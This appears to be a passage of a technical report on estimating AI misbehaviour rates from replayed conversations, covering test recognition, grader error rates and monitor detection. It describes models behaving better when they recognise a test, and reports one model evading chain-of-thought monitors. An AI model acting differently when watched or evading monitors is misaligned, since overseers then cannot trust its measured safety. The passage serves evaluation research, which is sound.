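A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is. If it misbehaves in one of every 1,000 answers when it doesn't recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be one in 100,000.

Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests than purpose-written tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, and separately checked how often its chain of thought contained references to a possible safety test or reasoning about how it might be judged.

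| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions a safety test | Considers how it is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |

The similar figures in the first two rows show that GPT-5.2 did not treat replays as obvious tests. They do not rule out that some model could tell replays from real use. The classifier had to distinguish tests from real use in general, and it was not trained to notice an outdated prefix or an unrealistic tool reply.

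Newer models may be better at recognising tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. It warned that a sharp drop in misbehaviour by future models could be cause for more concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, concluded that its results for GPT-6 Astra were much less useful because the model was aware of being tested. The halving of serious flags for GPT-6 Astra could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

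### Errors by the grader

Even with perfect replays, a forecast is only a count of the answers that the grader flags. Suppose a misbehaviour has a true rate of 10⁻⁵, and the grader detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a million answers:

- 10 are failures, and the grader flags 9 of them.
- 999,990 are harmless, and the grader flags about 100 of them.

About 92 per cent of the flags are false, and the measured rate is 11 times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the number of flags would rise only from 109 to 118, and a tester could easily mistake that increase for noise.

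Checking the forecast after release does not expose this problem, because the same grader would also flag about 109 answers per million in real use. The forecast would look almost perfect even though nearly all the flags were wrong both before and after release.

In principle, a tester can correct for known error rates. If s is the share of failures that the grader detects, f the share of harmless answers that it flags, and q the total share flagged, the true rate is

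p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example this gives 10⁻⁵, but only if the tester knows f very precisely. If the tester's estimate of f is 10 per cent too low, the formula gives about twice the true rate, and if it is 10 per cent too high, the formula gives a negative rate. Measuring f to within 10 per cent would take about a million answers already known to be harmless. Having people review the 109 flags is much easier, though it does not find failures that the grader missed.

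OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports some detection rates for the company's monitor of coding agents. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as seriously misaligned, the monitor gave the right severity 97.6 per cent of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it rated only 69 per cent as serious. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed the description of each known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases as at least moderate, but fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases it rates as serious.

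Detecting a lie often depends on the model's chain of thought, since a false statement is a lie only if the model had reason to think it false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of its chain of thought, though the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. If a grader misses nearly every case of a behaviour, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be close to zero, so they will agree.
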